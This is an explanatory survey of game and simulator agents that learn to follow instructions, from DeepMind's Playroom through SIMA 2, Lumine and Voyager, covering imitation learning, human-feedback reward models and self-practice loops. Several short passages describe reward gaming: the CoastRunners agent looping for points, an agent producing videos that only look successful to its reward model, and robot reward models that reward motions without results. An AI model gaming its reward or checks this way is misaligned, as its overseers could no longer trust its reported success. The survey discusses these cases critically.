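In 2020 a team at DeepMind published the first of several papers on agents that learned from recordings of people giving each other tasks in a virtual house. People made up the instructions and judged the results. The team first trained agents to imitate the recordings, and by 2022 was using human feedback to improve the agents.

### The setter and the solver

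*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) describes the Playroom, an L-shaped room that a program fills with a new selection of toys and furniture for every episode. Two people each control a robot that can walk, look around, and pick up or move objects, and they can type messages to each other.

One person, the setter, sees a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a hint such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter looks around the room and makes up an instruction to suit it. The other person, the solver, tries to carry it out. The setter ends the episode when the solver has succeeded or clearly failed. Otherwise, it ends after two minutes.

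The prompts were a compromise between free play and scripted instructions. The researchers thought that people left to play freely would settle into a few habits and skip simple things, such as naming objects. Scripting every instruction would have required the researchers to predict how people talk. With 24 basic prompts, they collected 610,608 episodes, about two years of play, containing 320,144 different messages from setters.

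Some instructions were ambiguous. One setter, probably looking at a red toy plane, asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also near the table, and the researchers counted this as a success. A program that checked only for the plane would have counted it as a failure.

### Why cloning drifts

The team wanted people to judge the agent, but an untrained agent almost never does anything worth rewarding. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about that many to see one success. The team therefore started with behavioural cloning.

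The agent received a small picture of the room and the text of the chat, and chose its actions 15 times a second. Human solvers took 28 seconds on average, which would be about 400 choices for the agent. Cloning trains the agent only on situations that people got into. Someone fetching a ball seldom ends up pressed against a wardrobe, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get away from one. If the agent turns too far and ends up there, it is likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from anything in the recordings.

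These errors can add up quickly. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of its steps in a 400-step task. If each mistake spoils only one step, the agent loses 0.4 steps on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses about 70. The loss grows in proportion to the task's length when the agent recovers immediately, but can grow as fast as the square of the length when it never does.

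### A reward for acting like a person

To teach the agent to recover, the researchers let it practise in the simulator and rewarded it for getting into situations like those in the recordings. They used a form of generative adversarial imitation learning, which adds a second network called the discriminator, D. It looks at a short sequence *s* of what the solver saw, including the instruction, and estimates the probability that the solver was a person. Training the discriminator reduces this loss:

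L = −E[ln D(*s*)] over the human recordings − E[ln(1 − D(*s*))] over the agent's episodes.

At each step, the agent receives the reward

r = −ln(1 − D(*s*)).

If the discriminator gives a 10 percent probability that a person is playing, the reward is about 0.11, and at 90 percent it is about 2.3. An agent stuck at the wardrobe can therefore get a higher reward by turning round and going to the ball. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to detect smaller differences between the agent's play and a person's. In theory, training ends when it can no longer distinguish them.

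AGILE, the 2018 method, also learned its reward from examples, but its examples showed completed instructions, whereas the Playroom's were recordings of people, including their mistakes. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the recordings contain misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention, and that imitation can't separate skill from error.

The discriminator could also learn to recognize the recordings by irrelevant details, such as the exact shade of a few pixels. To discourage this, the researchers randomly cropped and rotated its images. They also trained both networks to judge whether a picture and an instruction came from the same episode. In one example, the agent earned reward for finding a white robot and putting it on a bed, as instructed. When the researchers replayed the episode to the discriminator but changed the robot's colour in the instruction, the same actions earned much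 less reward.

During practice, a copy of the agent played the setter and gave the instructions, having learned that role from the recordings. In the best version, half of the practice episodes instead recreated a recorded room and replayed what the human setter had done there.

People watched videos of each version and judged whether it had carried out the instruction:

| Solver | Success rate |
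|---|---|
| Cloning, without the instruction | under 5% |
| Cloning | 20% |
| Cloning and extra learning tasks | 37% |
| The same, with practice for the adversarial reward | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human setters | 57% |
| People | over 90% |

The best agent succeeded 59 percent of the time with live human setters. The first row shows that agents could rarely succeed by guessing the task from the room. The extra learning tasks raised the success rate by 17 percentage points, and practice with the adversarial reward added another 10. In a simpler test that involved putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained with the adversarial reward but without cloning learned nothing.

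The agent could also follow instructions that combined familiar words in new ways. The researchers removed every training episode with an orange duck in the room but kept episodes with other orange objects and other ducks. An agent trained on the remaining episodes was almost as good at lifting an orange duck as one trained on all of them.

### A simpler agent in a bigger house

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) moved the work to the Playhouse, which has several rooms. Each episode lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions. The training recordings totalled nearly three years of play and included 778,808 different instructions.

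The researchers trained the new agent, MIA, with a simpler method. They dropped the adversarial reward and an extra task that had relied on the simulator to list the objects in view, and went back to cloning together with the task of matching pictures to instructions. MIA received a new picture about four times a second and chose eight small movements at a time, which improved its performance, though the researchers weren't sure why. When they trained MIA on the 2020 recordings, it did 20 percent better on average than the earlier cloning agent in scripted tests, so the improvement didn't come only from more data.

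MIA succeeded in just over 70 percent of live interactions, in which the setters weren't trying to make it fail. The 75 percent reported in the abstract of *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) is MIA's success rate as a share of the human rate.

MIA couldn't follow instructions containing nouns or verbs that were missing from its training data. For example, the data didn't include "clear", in the sense of removing everything from a table or shelf, and MIA couldn't do the task. After further training that included about an hour of people clearing surfaces, it nearly reached its peak performance on the task. It needed less than 12 hours of recordings to learn to lift a drum and name its colour. A user of the block-building system Voxelurn could define a new phrase with a single typed example, but only by combining things the system could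 already do.

### Marking progress and mistakes

Human feedback became practical once the agent could act sensibly most of the time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how people instructed the imitation agent while the researchers recorded the results. In some sessions, a second person watched and took over the agent's robot when the agent went wrong.

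Raters then went through the videos and marked moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. When a setter wanted the orange duck moved to a bedroom shelf, for example, the raters' guidelines counted picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as progress. Picking up something else, going into the wrong room and knocking over other objects counted as mistakes. Asking a relevant question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, also counted as progress. Raters made about 5.1 million marks in 364,690 episodes.

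Many other projects had asked people which of two attempts they preferred. Attempts are harder to compare in the Playhouse, where one episode might involve stacking books and another answering questions about a sofa, so the team instead compared two moments in the same episode. The later moment should be better if the rater marked progress between them and worse if the rater marked a mistake.

The reward model is a network that gives each moment *t* a score U(*t*), called its utility, based on everything the solver has seen so far. For an earlier moment *t*₁ and a later one *t*₂, training reduces one of these losses:

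- −ln σ(U(*t*₂) − U(*t*₁)) if there are only progress marks between them
- −ln σ(U(*t*₁) − U(*t*₂)) if there are only mistake marks between them

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If a rater marked progress and the utility rises by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If the utility falls by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the network more. The method skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them, and pushes the two utilities closer together if there are no marks between them.

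The researchers also created examples of failure by replacing the instruction in some episodes with one from another episode. The solver's actions then almost never matched the instruction, so the model had to take the words into account.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(*t* + 1) − U(*t*), so the rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. In the boat race *CoastRunners*, an agent could keep scoring by hitting the same targets repeatedly. But in the Playhouse, repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it should add nothing to the total, provided the model subtracts as much for each drop as it added for the pickup.

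The researchers trained the imitation agent further with this reward, while continuing to train it on the human recordings. They again recreated recorded rooms for the agent to practice in and replayed the human setters' behavior.

### Before and after human feedback

The new agent succeeded in 89 percent of live interactions, compared with just over 70 percent for MIA in a similar test the year before. The paper gives the new agent's success rate as 93 percent of the human rate in one place and 92 percent in another. Live tests may understate the improvement because people tend to give weaker agents slightly easier instructions, according to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), which describes the Standardised Test Suite, a set of recorded situations for comparing agents.

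The success rate roughly doubled in a scripted test of putting one object next to another. By then, more training on the recordings alone had stopped helping. The new agent also did better than an imitation agent more than twice its size, so the improvement did not come simply from a bigger network.

The researchers repeated the process for one kind of task, building towers. They collected and marked 55,000 episodes, trained an agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained again. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates:

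| Tower builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds of feedback | 72% |
| People | 61% |

An agent can therefore do better than the people it first learned from, although this took more than 120,000 episodes for one kind of task. Feedback helped less with answering questions than with moving objects.

### Why the team preferred human judgment

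The team's main argument was that nobody can write a program to check most of what people ask for. To check "lift", for example, a programmer has to decide how high is high enough, and whether a table needs to go as high as a cup. A program that checks answers to questions about colour has to accept "blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" where each is reasonable. When the researchers corrected their scoring program for counting questions, scores changed by up to 30 percent.

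The meaning of even simple words depends on the situation. Someone who asks for a ball "close to the box" probably doesn't want it inside the box, even though that is as close as it can get. A person can judge such a case without first defining "close".

To compare the two kinds of reward, the team also trained an agent with programmed rewards on six scripted tasks, such as lifting an object or counting. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people. This is good evidence against relying on those six rewards, but weaker evidence against programmed rewards in general, because the agent had practised only six kinds of task, while the agent with the learned reward had practised whatever the setters asked for.

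Human raters find it easier to judge what is happening now than what will matter later. If they usually mark putting an object down as a mistake, the agent may avoid doing so even when it needs to clear the way. The reward model is also reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, so the researchers need new ratings as the agent's behaviour changes.

Later researchers tried to make reward models work more widely. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) started with a network already trained on images and text, and adapted it using human judgments. In a simulated household, the adapted network handled unfamiliar wording and scenes better than reward models built specifically for the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 such models on videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts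 well enough to select the better ones. But their moment-by-moment scores matched the time elapsed in the attempt more closely than the state of the task. A robot that went through the usual steps without achieving anything could therefore still earn reward.

### What the agent could be told

In *Quake III Arena*, a programmer decided what each order meant, and in BabyAI, programmers wrote the rules for checking each instruction. The Playhouse team left both the meaning and the checking to other people, so the agents learned things the researchers hadn't planned, such as building a row of objects in two alternating colours or finding an object similar to one the user was holding.

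But nobody could list the instructions an agent would follow, as van Waveren could list 17 kinds of command for his bots. The Playhouse researchers had to try an instruction and see. Whether it worked depended largely on whether setters had asked for something similar. The 2020 prompts covered lifting, arranging, counting and naming colours, but not guarding. An agent would have learned to guard a red door only if enough setters had thought to ask for it, perhaps when a prompt let them choose any activity. Setters also ended each 2020 episode once the task was done, which doesn't suit an order to keep doing something.

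The researchers still had some control over the agent's behaviour through the prompts and the raters' guidelines. A programmer can write a rule against a scripted character knocking things over, whereas the Playhouse team asked raters to mark this as a mistake. Whether the agent avoided it depended on how consistently the raters marked it and how well the reward model and the agent learned from their marks.

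These success rates measure whether an agent finished a task, not whether it would stop or change course when told to. Practice with replayed setters couldn't teach this well, because a recording can't react to the agent. If the agent picked up the wrong duck, no one was there to say "no, the other one". The researchers also tried practice with a trained setter agent, which can react. Agents trained this way did as well with live setters as those trained with replayed ones, but worse on difficult recorded instructions.

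Abi Raad and colleagues later used setters and solvers to collect some of the training data for SIMA. Its successor, *SIMA 2*, also trained in the Playhouse, where people had set the tasks and judged the results. In some of its other training, Gemini models did both.

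## SIMA and other agents that play from the screen, 2022 to 2026

Commercial games offer much larger worlds than the Playhouse, but few let outside programs read their internal records. From 2022, several groups trained agents to play such games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Most computer games accept these controls, so one agent can in principle move from game to game.

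### Adding text control to a Minecraft player

The many hours of *Minecraft* video online don't show which keys the players pressed. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI addressed this with Video PreTraining (VPT). They recorded the key presses of paid players, trained one network to infer the keys from the picture, and used it to label 70,000 hours of web video. A second network then learned to play by imitating the videos. It mostly ran around and explored, and text instructions usually had little effect on what it did.

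In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) trained VPT further to follow short instructions. They used MineCLIP, a network other researchers had trained on *Minecraft* videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP turns a 16-frame clip or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and it produces similar lists for a clip and a text that describes it.

Lifshitz and colleagues first trained the agent to reach goals given as video clips. They picked several random moments in each recording of play and treated the 16 frames ending at each moment as the goal of the actions leading up to it. If the player was holding dirt at one of these moments, the digging before it became an example of how to get dirt. This method, called hindsight relabelling, needs no written labels. Because each recording had several goals, the agent also practised with goals that changed partway through.

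A small second network then learned to turn the numbers representing a text into the numbers representing a matching clip. This step did need labels, but only 2,000 instructions written by hand and 8,000 from a language model. The additional training cost $60 in computing, not counting the far more expensive training of VPT and MineCLIP.

When told to gather dirt, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much as VPT did without instructions. That comparison favors STEVE-1, because nothing directed VPT to gather dirt. Compared with the version of VPT that received text, STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood, in half the time.

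STEVE-1 almost never built a tower when the researchers gave it only that goal, because it first needed something to build with. When they gave it the goal of gathering dirt and then the goal of building, it succeeded half the time.

The wording of an instruction also affected STEVE-1's performance in ways a user wouldn't expect. The agent collected 9 blocks of dirt on average when told to "get dirt", and 27 when told to "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". Unlike a text adventure, STEVE-1 accepts any sentence, but its users still had to experiment to find the wording that worked best.

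### Classifier-free guidance

STEVE-1 got much of its responsiveness from classifier-free guidance, a technique that Lifshitz and colleagues borrowed from image generators. At every step, the program runs the policy twice, once with the instruction and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference. If *s* is the score that the network gives an action *a*, the new score is

s_guided(a) = s(a | picture, instruction) + λ [s(a | picture, instruction) − s(a | picture)].

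The number λ sets the strength of the exaggeration, and at λ = 0 the policy stays as it was. The program turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The formula is therefore equivalent to

p_guided(a) ∝ p(a | picture, instruction) × [p(a | picture, instruction) / p(a | picture)]^λ.

Suppose a learned sentry sees a blue door straight ahead and a red door to the left, and the user types "guard the red door". The probabilities might be:

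| Action | No instruction | With instruction | Guided, λ = 1 | Guided, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 70% | 50% | 28% | 0.7% |
| Turn left | 20% | 40% | 64% | 98.5% |
| Turn right | 10% | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |

The instruction doubles the probability of turning left, so at λ = 1 the formula multiplies that action's probability of 0.4 by 2, giving 0.8. Walking forward gets 0.5 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.36, and turning right stays at 0.1. Dividing each result by their total of 1.26 gives the percentages in the fourth column. Without guidance, the sentry would most likely have walked towards the blue door, even though the instruction had affected its policy.

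STEVE-1 performed best with λ between 5 and 7, collecting 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without guidance. Performance fell at higher values, possibly because the formula favors actions based on how much the instruction raises their probability, regardless of whether they are sensible. If the instruction had raised the probability of some odd action tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, that action would have become far more likely than turning left at λ = 5.

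Lifshitz and colleagues hid the goal from the network 10 percent of the time during training to make the second calculation possible. Abi Raad and colleagues used the same technique in SIMA and found that it made the agent follow instructions noticeably better in three research environments. They point out that guidance affects controllability without any retraining. But guidance only amplifies what the network has already learned about the words, so if the network has confused red with orange, an agent told to go to the red door will go to the orange one more reliably.

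### SIMA and transfer between games

STEVE-1 played only *Minecraft*. SIMA's makers wanted one agent that could follow instructions in any 3D world, so they assembled more than ten worlds. Four were research environments, including the Playhouse. The others were commercial games that they used in partnership with the developers. These included *No Man's Sky*, where the player explores planets, *Valheim*, a survival game based on Norse myth, and *Goat Simulator 3*, where the player controls a destructive goat.

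People produced the training data in two ways. In some recordings, a setter and a solver worked together, this time sharing one screen. In others, one person played freely and added descriptions afterwards. The second method is easier to run, but *SIMA 2* notes that the descriptions didn't cause the actions. A player who came across berries while looking for a cave might later have labelled that stretch of play "collect berries".

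SIMA processes the screen image with two networks pretrained on large collections of pictures and videos and then trained further on games. A separate network encodes the instruction. Other networks combine these outputs with a memory of earlier frames and choose eight actions at a time. Commercial games keep running while an agent computes, so SIMA learned to predict the keys a person would press shortly after the frame it received.

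The researchers focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, such as "mine carbon" or "go to your ship". For longer tasks, the user has to give a series of instructions. The user therefore does the planning, much as in a text adventure, and has frequent chances to change course.

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a specialist agent for each of seven environments to find out whether training in many games helped. SIMA outperformed the specialist in every environment, by 67 percent on average. Training in one game therefore helped in others, perhaps because walking, turning and picking things up work much the same way in most of them.

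They then trained agents on all the environments except one and tested them in the one left out. These agents could often follow general instructions such as "go down the hill". They could also grab an object of a named colour, since most games use the left mouse button for that. They were worse at actions specific to the game. In *Goat Simulator 3*, the agent that hadn't trained on the game did about as well overall as the agent trained only on it, but the researchers had little data from that game, so the comparison wasn't a demanding one. The *Goat Simulator 3* test was still the cleanest, because in some of the other tests the vision networks had already learned from pictures of the held-out game.

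SIMA was far from reliable even in familiar games. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, it succeeded 34 percent of the time, against 60 percent for experienced players judged by the same strict standard. It struggled most with combat, building and using tools, which need precise movements or a good sense of space.

### A language model at the keyboard

SIMA had learned language only from the game recordings, so its vocabulary was limited to the words people had used in them. It also couldn't reply to the user. For *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of its Gemini model that had already learned from a vast amount of text and images.

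SIMA 2 is built on a language model, so it writes its actions as text in a fixed format. An ordinary program parses this text into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 keys. A text adventure's parser limits how the player can phrase an order, but this one is between the agent and the game, so it limits only how the agent can write its actions.

Most of the training data again came from recordings of people playing. These recordings contain no conversation or reasoning, so the researchers added a smaller set they call bridge data. They chose recordings of successful play and had Gemini Pro, a larger model, write what the player might have been thinking and saying at each point, consistent with what was on the screen. SIMA 2 learned from these examples to write brief reasoning, speak to the user and press keys, combining these as needed.

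SIMA 2's reasoning can affect its actions, because the network takes it as input when choosing which keys to press next. But Gemini Pro wrote the training examples of this reasoning after a person had already acted. Unlike SHRDLU's explanations, SIMA 2's may not give the actual cause of its actions.

For the reinforcement learning that followed, people explored from random points in the games and suggested tasks that a player could do from there. The researchers found more tasks by running their checking programs over the human recordings, and removed any tasks that a person couldn't finish within the time limit. Some tasks were questions about what was on the screen, with answers supplied by people.

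Built on Gemini, SIMA 2 can follow instructions unlike any in its game data. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote in its reasoning that this meant the red house down the street, and went there. It follows instructions in French, German and Chinese, although the instructions in its game data were all in English, and it took an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an order to chop down a tree. A user can also draw on a picture of the screen to show it where to go.

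SIMA 2 can answer questions by going to look. In *No Man's Sky*, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked over, read the label that appeared on the screen, and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

Gemini Pro also directed SIMA 2 by watching the recent video at intervals and issuing instructions. In one session the user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". When the user then asked the combined agent to close the inventory, it opened it, and when asked to jump, it stayed on the ground. No scripted character in the earlier sections could have accepted such an order, because it changes the meaning of all the orders after it. The order also makes the agent harder to direct for anyone who hasn't seen that first message.

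### How well SIMA 2 plays

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced players. The players had to work within the agents' time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without those limits. SIMA 2 was nearly as good as people at using and moving objects, but still clearly worse at combat and gathering resources.

The researchers also tested SIMA 2 in *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village, and in *Minecraft*, both of which they had kept out of its training. The *Minecraft* test had 50 kinds of task. SIMA managed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26. *ASKA* is arguably the better test of generalization because it first went on sale in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it than about *Minecraft*.

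People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts in about 32 percent of the tasks they tried in *ASKA* and 19 percent in *Minecraft*. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner. They caution against relying heavily on the comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time, while the agent mostly failed by searching in the wrong places. People also improved so quickly that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

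Gemini's general knowledge alone can't explain these results. Without training on game data, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent, even after considerable work on their prompts. Both models could presumably have explained how to chop down a tree, but pressing the right keys at the right moment is a separate skill that required training.

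The training cost the model some of its other abilities. This table shows the change in its scores on three standard tests, as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score:

| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

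*SIMA 2* calls these losses modest. That is fair for programming, but in mathematics a model that had scored 80 would have dropped to about 60 after the first stage. The losses are small only compared with those in other projects, where training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation.

The researchers also report that SIMA 2 has trouble with very long tasks that need many steps of reasoning and repeated checks on whether a goal has been met. Its memory covers only a short stretch of its interactions, because a longer memory would slow its responses. Precise keyboard and mouse control and complicated 3D scenes also remain difficult.

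### Practice without human players

A new game would normally require new recordings of people playing it. The SIMA 2 team tried to avoid this with a loop of three models:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current scene and proposes something the agent could probably do there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. It considers whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unnecessary.

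The agent then trains on its own scored attempts, and the loop repeats. The researchers wrote the scoring rules and adjusted them until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos. They count a score of 50 or more as a success.

They first tried the loop in *ASKA* without the task setter, using a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

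These figures come from the same reward model that scored the training attempts. If that model gave high scores to videos that only looked successful, the agent would have learned to produce such videos, and its scores would have risen even if it hadn't improved at the tasks. The model's early agreement with human preferences makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training changes what the agent does. The robot reward models that Liang and colleagues tested had a similar fault.

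A second experiment in *ASKA* provides better evidence. This time the task setter chose the tasks and focused on skills the agent lacked, such as using the game's unusual crafting menu. A person then instructed the agent through the game's technology tree, the order in which players can build things. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Inflated scores from the reward model can't explain that, because the game requires the right materials to build a shelter. However, this was one demonstration in one game, and a person chose each step.

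People have less direct influence in this loop than they had in the Playhouse. They write the prompt for the task setter and the rules for the reward model, and any gap in those rules can affect thousands of attempts before anyone watches one.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

The loop still needs a game to run in, and researchers can't easily run thousands of copies of a commercial game at once because each copy runs in real time and needs its own graphics processor. Google DeepMind (2024) argued in its announcement of Genie 2 that a shortage of rich and varied environments had long held back the training of general agents. Genie 2 is a world model, a network that generates a world as video by predicting what should appear next when someone presses a key. It could keep a world going for up to 20 seconds.

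Google DeepMind tested Genie 3, the successor to Genie 2, by giving SIMA goals to reach in worlds that Genie 3 generated. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, Genie 3 is not given the agent's goal and simulates only the results of the agent's actions. If it were given the goal, it might simply show the agent succeeding, regardless of what the agent did.

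The *SIMA 2* researchers later ran their practice loop inside Genie 3. They trained the agent on tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in generated countryside, such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks. The reward model was again Gemini, so the earlier doubt about the scores applies here.

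Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedWorld-200K*, used a generated world to prepare an agent for a real game. They began with more than 200,000 short clips from about 150 games. A program estimated how the camera had moved in each clip and converted the movement into steps and turns, and a vision-language model wrote a matching instruction, such as "Navigate to the wooden gate structure". The small model they trained on these examples takes one picture and an instruction and outputs the entire sequence of moves, usually about ten. Unlike SIMA 2, it therefore can't correct mistakes along the way.

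The researchers then wanted to adapt the agent to *Grand Theft Auto V*, which was not in the clips. They let it practise in a video world model instead of the game. One model wrote instructions and judged the attempts, much as in SIMA 2's loop, and training made the better attempt in each pair more likely. They tested the agent by comparing its moves with recorded routes from the game itself:

| Measure | Before practice | After practice |
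|---|---|---|
| Distance from the correct end point, in steps | 48.9 | 13.4 |
| Similarity to the recorded route (maximum 100) | 66.1 | 92.7 |
| Correct general direction | 84.4% | 82.8% |

The scores on this test didn't come from the model that judged the practice, so they are more convincing than SIMA 2's scores on its fixed list of tasks. The agent ended up much closer to its target but was no better at choosing the direction. It had probably learned how far one step goes in this game but little about what instructions mean. Feng and colleagues give learning the step length as one purpose of the practice.

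Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* suggests that agents like SIMA could eventually learn new skills in its worlds, but reports no results with SIMA. Details of these worlds can drift as the simulation goes on, and Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, which is long enough for "go to the campfire" but not for building a shelter in *ASKA*.

### Lumine and hours-long missions

Other developers have built general game-playing agents on pretrained models. *SIMA 2* cites two from 2025, Game-TARS and Lumine. Game-TARS, like SIMA, is designed for many games. The Chinese company ByteDance trained Lumine on one, the large fantasy role-playing game *Genshin Impact*, and aimed for much longer tasks.

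*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that looks at the screen five times a second. Each time, it writes a short line of text giving a mouse movement and six groups of keys, each lasting a thirtieth of a second. Like SIMA 2, the agent starts from a model trained on text and images.

The developers first trained the agent on 1,731 hours of human play with almost no instructions attached. It learned to pick flowers, fight and follow roads, but it tended to continue whatever it was already doing. The developers then added 200 hours of play with instructions, which a language model wrote for the moments when a player switched activities, because an agent with this tendency most needs instructions then.

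After this stage, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of simple tasks in each of four categories: collecting things, combat, talking to characters and solving puzzles. It did worse on harder tasks. More detailed instructions often helped. For example, the agent succeeded 20 percent of the time when told to collect an item floating in the air, but every time when told to first climb the pillar on the right and then take the item from the top.

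Some of the agent's errors were failures to follow instructions. When told to defeat three slimes, a common type of monster, it might defeat two and wander off. When told to pick up the flower on the left, it sometimes turned away to look for another. Nearly half of all its errors, however, came from failing to see or recognize the right thing on the screen.

In the last stage, Lumine learned to plan. Annotators reviewed 15 hours of play and wrote down what the player was probably thinking at each decision, and the agent learned to write similar thoughts when the situation changed. It then played the first act of the game's story in 56 minutes. New players took 78 minutes on average, and people who had recently played the same act took 53. In three attempts at each of the act's five parts, it succeeded 14 times out of 15. The version without thoughts succeeded 10 times and was easily distracted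 by enemies and puzzles. Lumine also finished a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves* and a five-hour chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, two games it hadn't trained on.

Lumine manages these long missions by giving itself instructions. The user's order, "Complete the main storyline mission", guides the agent only until it writes its first thought. Each thought then guides its actions until the next one. In the 56-minute run it wrote 593 thoughts, and 8.8 percent of them contained errors, such as describing objects that weren't there or declaring a task finished too early. SIMA's user gives a new instruction about every ten seconds and can use it to correct a mistake, whereas Lumine's user gives only one for the whole mission. The completion times in *Lumine* therefore measure how well the agent can keep going by itself, not how well a person could redirect it during a mission.

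## Language models that issue game commands, 2023 to 2026

SIMA 2 and Lumine turn an instruction into key presses. In other systems, a language model writes formal commands, which the game or a library of functions carries out. *Zork* and *Suspended* had a similar layer of commands, but players had to find ones the game accepted, whereas in these systems a person states the goal in ordinary language and the model looks for the commands. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) uses the term "API-mediated games" for cases where a program describes the game's state in text and the model replies with function calls. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that a program makes available to other programs.

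Told to guard the red door, a model might write a program like this one, put into English:

```
go to the red door
repeat until told to stop:
    list the creatures within 8 metres
    if one of them is a monster, attack it
    otherwise, stay within 2 metres of the door
```

The model has assembled a handler for guarding, which no programmer had written, from functions for walking, looking and attacking. Anyone who reads the program before it runs can see that the sentry attacks only monsters, so it will let a human thief through.

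The functions also handle much of what agents acting from pixels find hard. A model that can call a "go to" function, for example, doesn't have to steer. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave several smaller models only the screen and buttons of a Game Boy. The best completed 49.3 percent of 500 short tasks, such as unlocking a door. The models coped fairly well with menus but often failed to walk up to an object and use it.

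### Voyager writes and keeps its own programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to *Minecraft* without further training. GPT-4 wrote JavaScript programs that called Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling a *Minecraft* player. The version of GPT-4 it used couldn't process images, so the model received a text description of the player's position, health, hunger and inventory, and of nearby blocks and creatures.

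In Voyager's main test, GPT-4 chose the tasks itself, without individual orders from a person. The overall goal was to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4's prompt included the tasks Voyager had completed and failed so far, and an instruction to propose a next task that wasn't too hard. Wang and colleagues call this part of the system the automatic curriculum.

GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task and ran it. The first version often failed, and the game's reply was added to the next prompt. After the message "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks", GPT-4 could add a step to get the planks. Another program called for an "acacia axe", which *Minecraft* doesn't have, and the error message led GPT-4 to replace it with a wooden axe. This is the same "guess the verb" problem, but here the model does the guessing and can retry within seconds.

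After each program ran, a second copy of GPT-4 checked the player's state to see whether the task was complete and suggested corrections if it wasn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moved on to another task. If the program worked, Voyager saved it in a skill library with a description of what it did. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and GPT-4 could call them from the new program. Users of the block-building system Voxelurn had combined definitions in much the same way, but Voyager wrote and tested its programs itself.

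The table gives the average number of prompting rounds that each system needed to make its first tool of each material. Each system had three runs of up to 160 rounds. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoGPT, a general program that splits a task into smaller ones, to *Minecraft*.

| System | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
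| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |

The library made little difference to the first two tools. It seems to have helped with the iron tool. Only the full version made a diamond tool, but it did so in only one of three runs, which is weak evidence. Other parts mattered more for exploration. The number of different items Voyager found fell by 93 percent when the researchers replaced the curriculum with a random one, and by 73 percent when they removed the second copy of GPT-4 that judged the results.

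A smaller test came closer to measuring how well Voyager followed instructions. The researchers put it in a new world with an empty inventory and asked for four specific items, including a compass and a bucket of lava. It produced each item in all three attempts, taking about 20 rounds on average. Without its skill library, it still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but took about 30 rounds, so most of the ability came from GPT-4 and the cycle of writing and correcting code.

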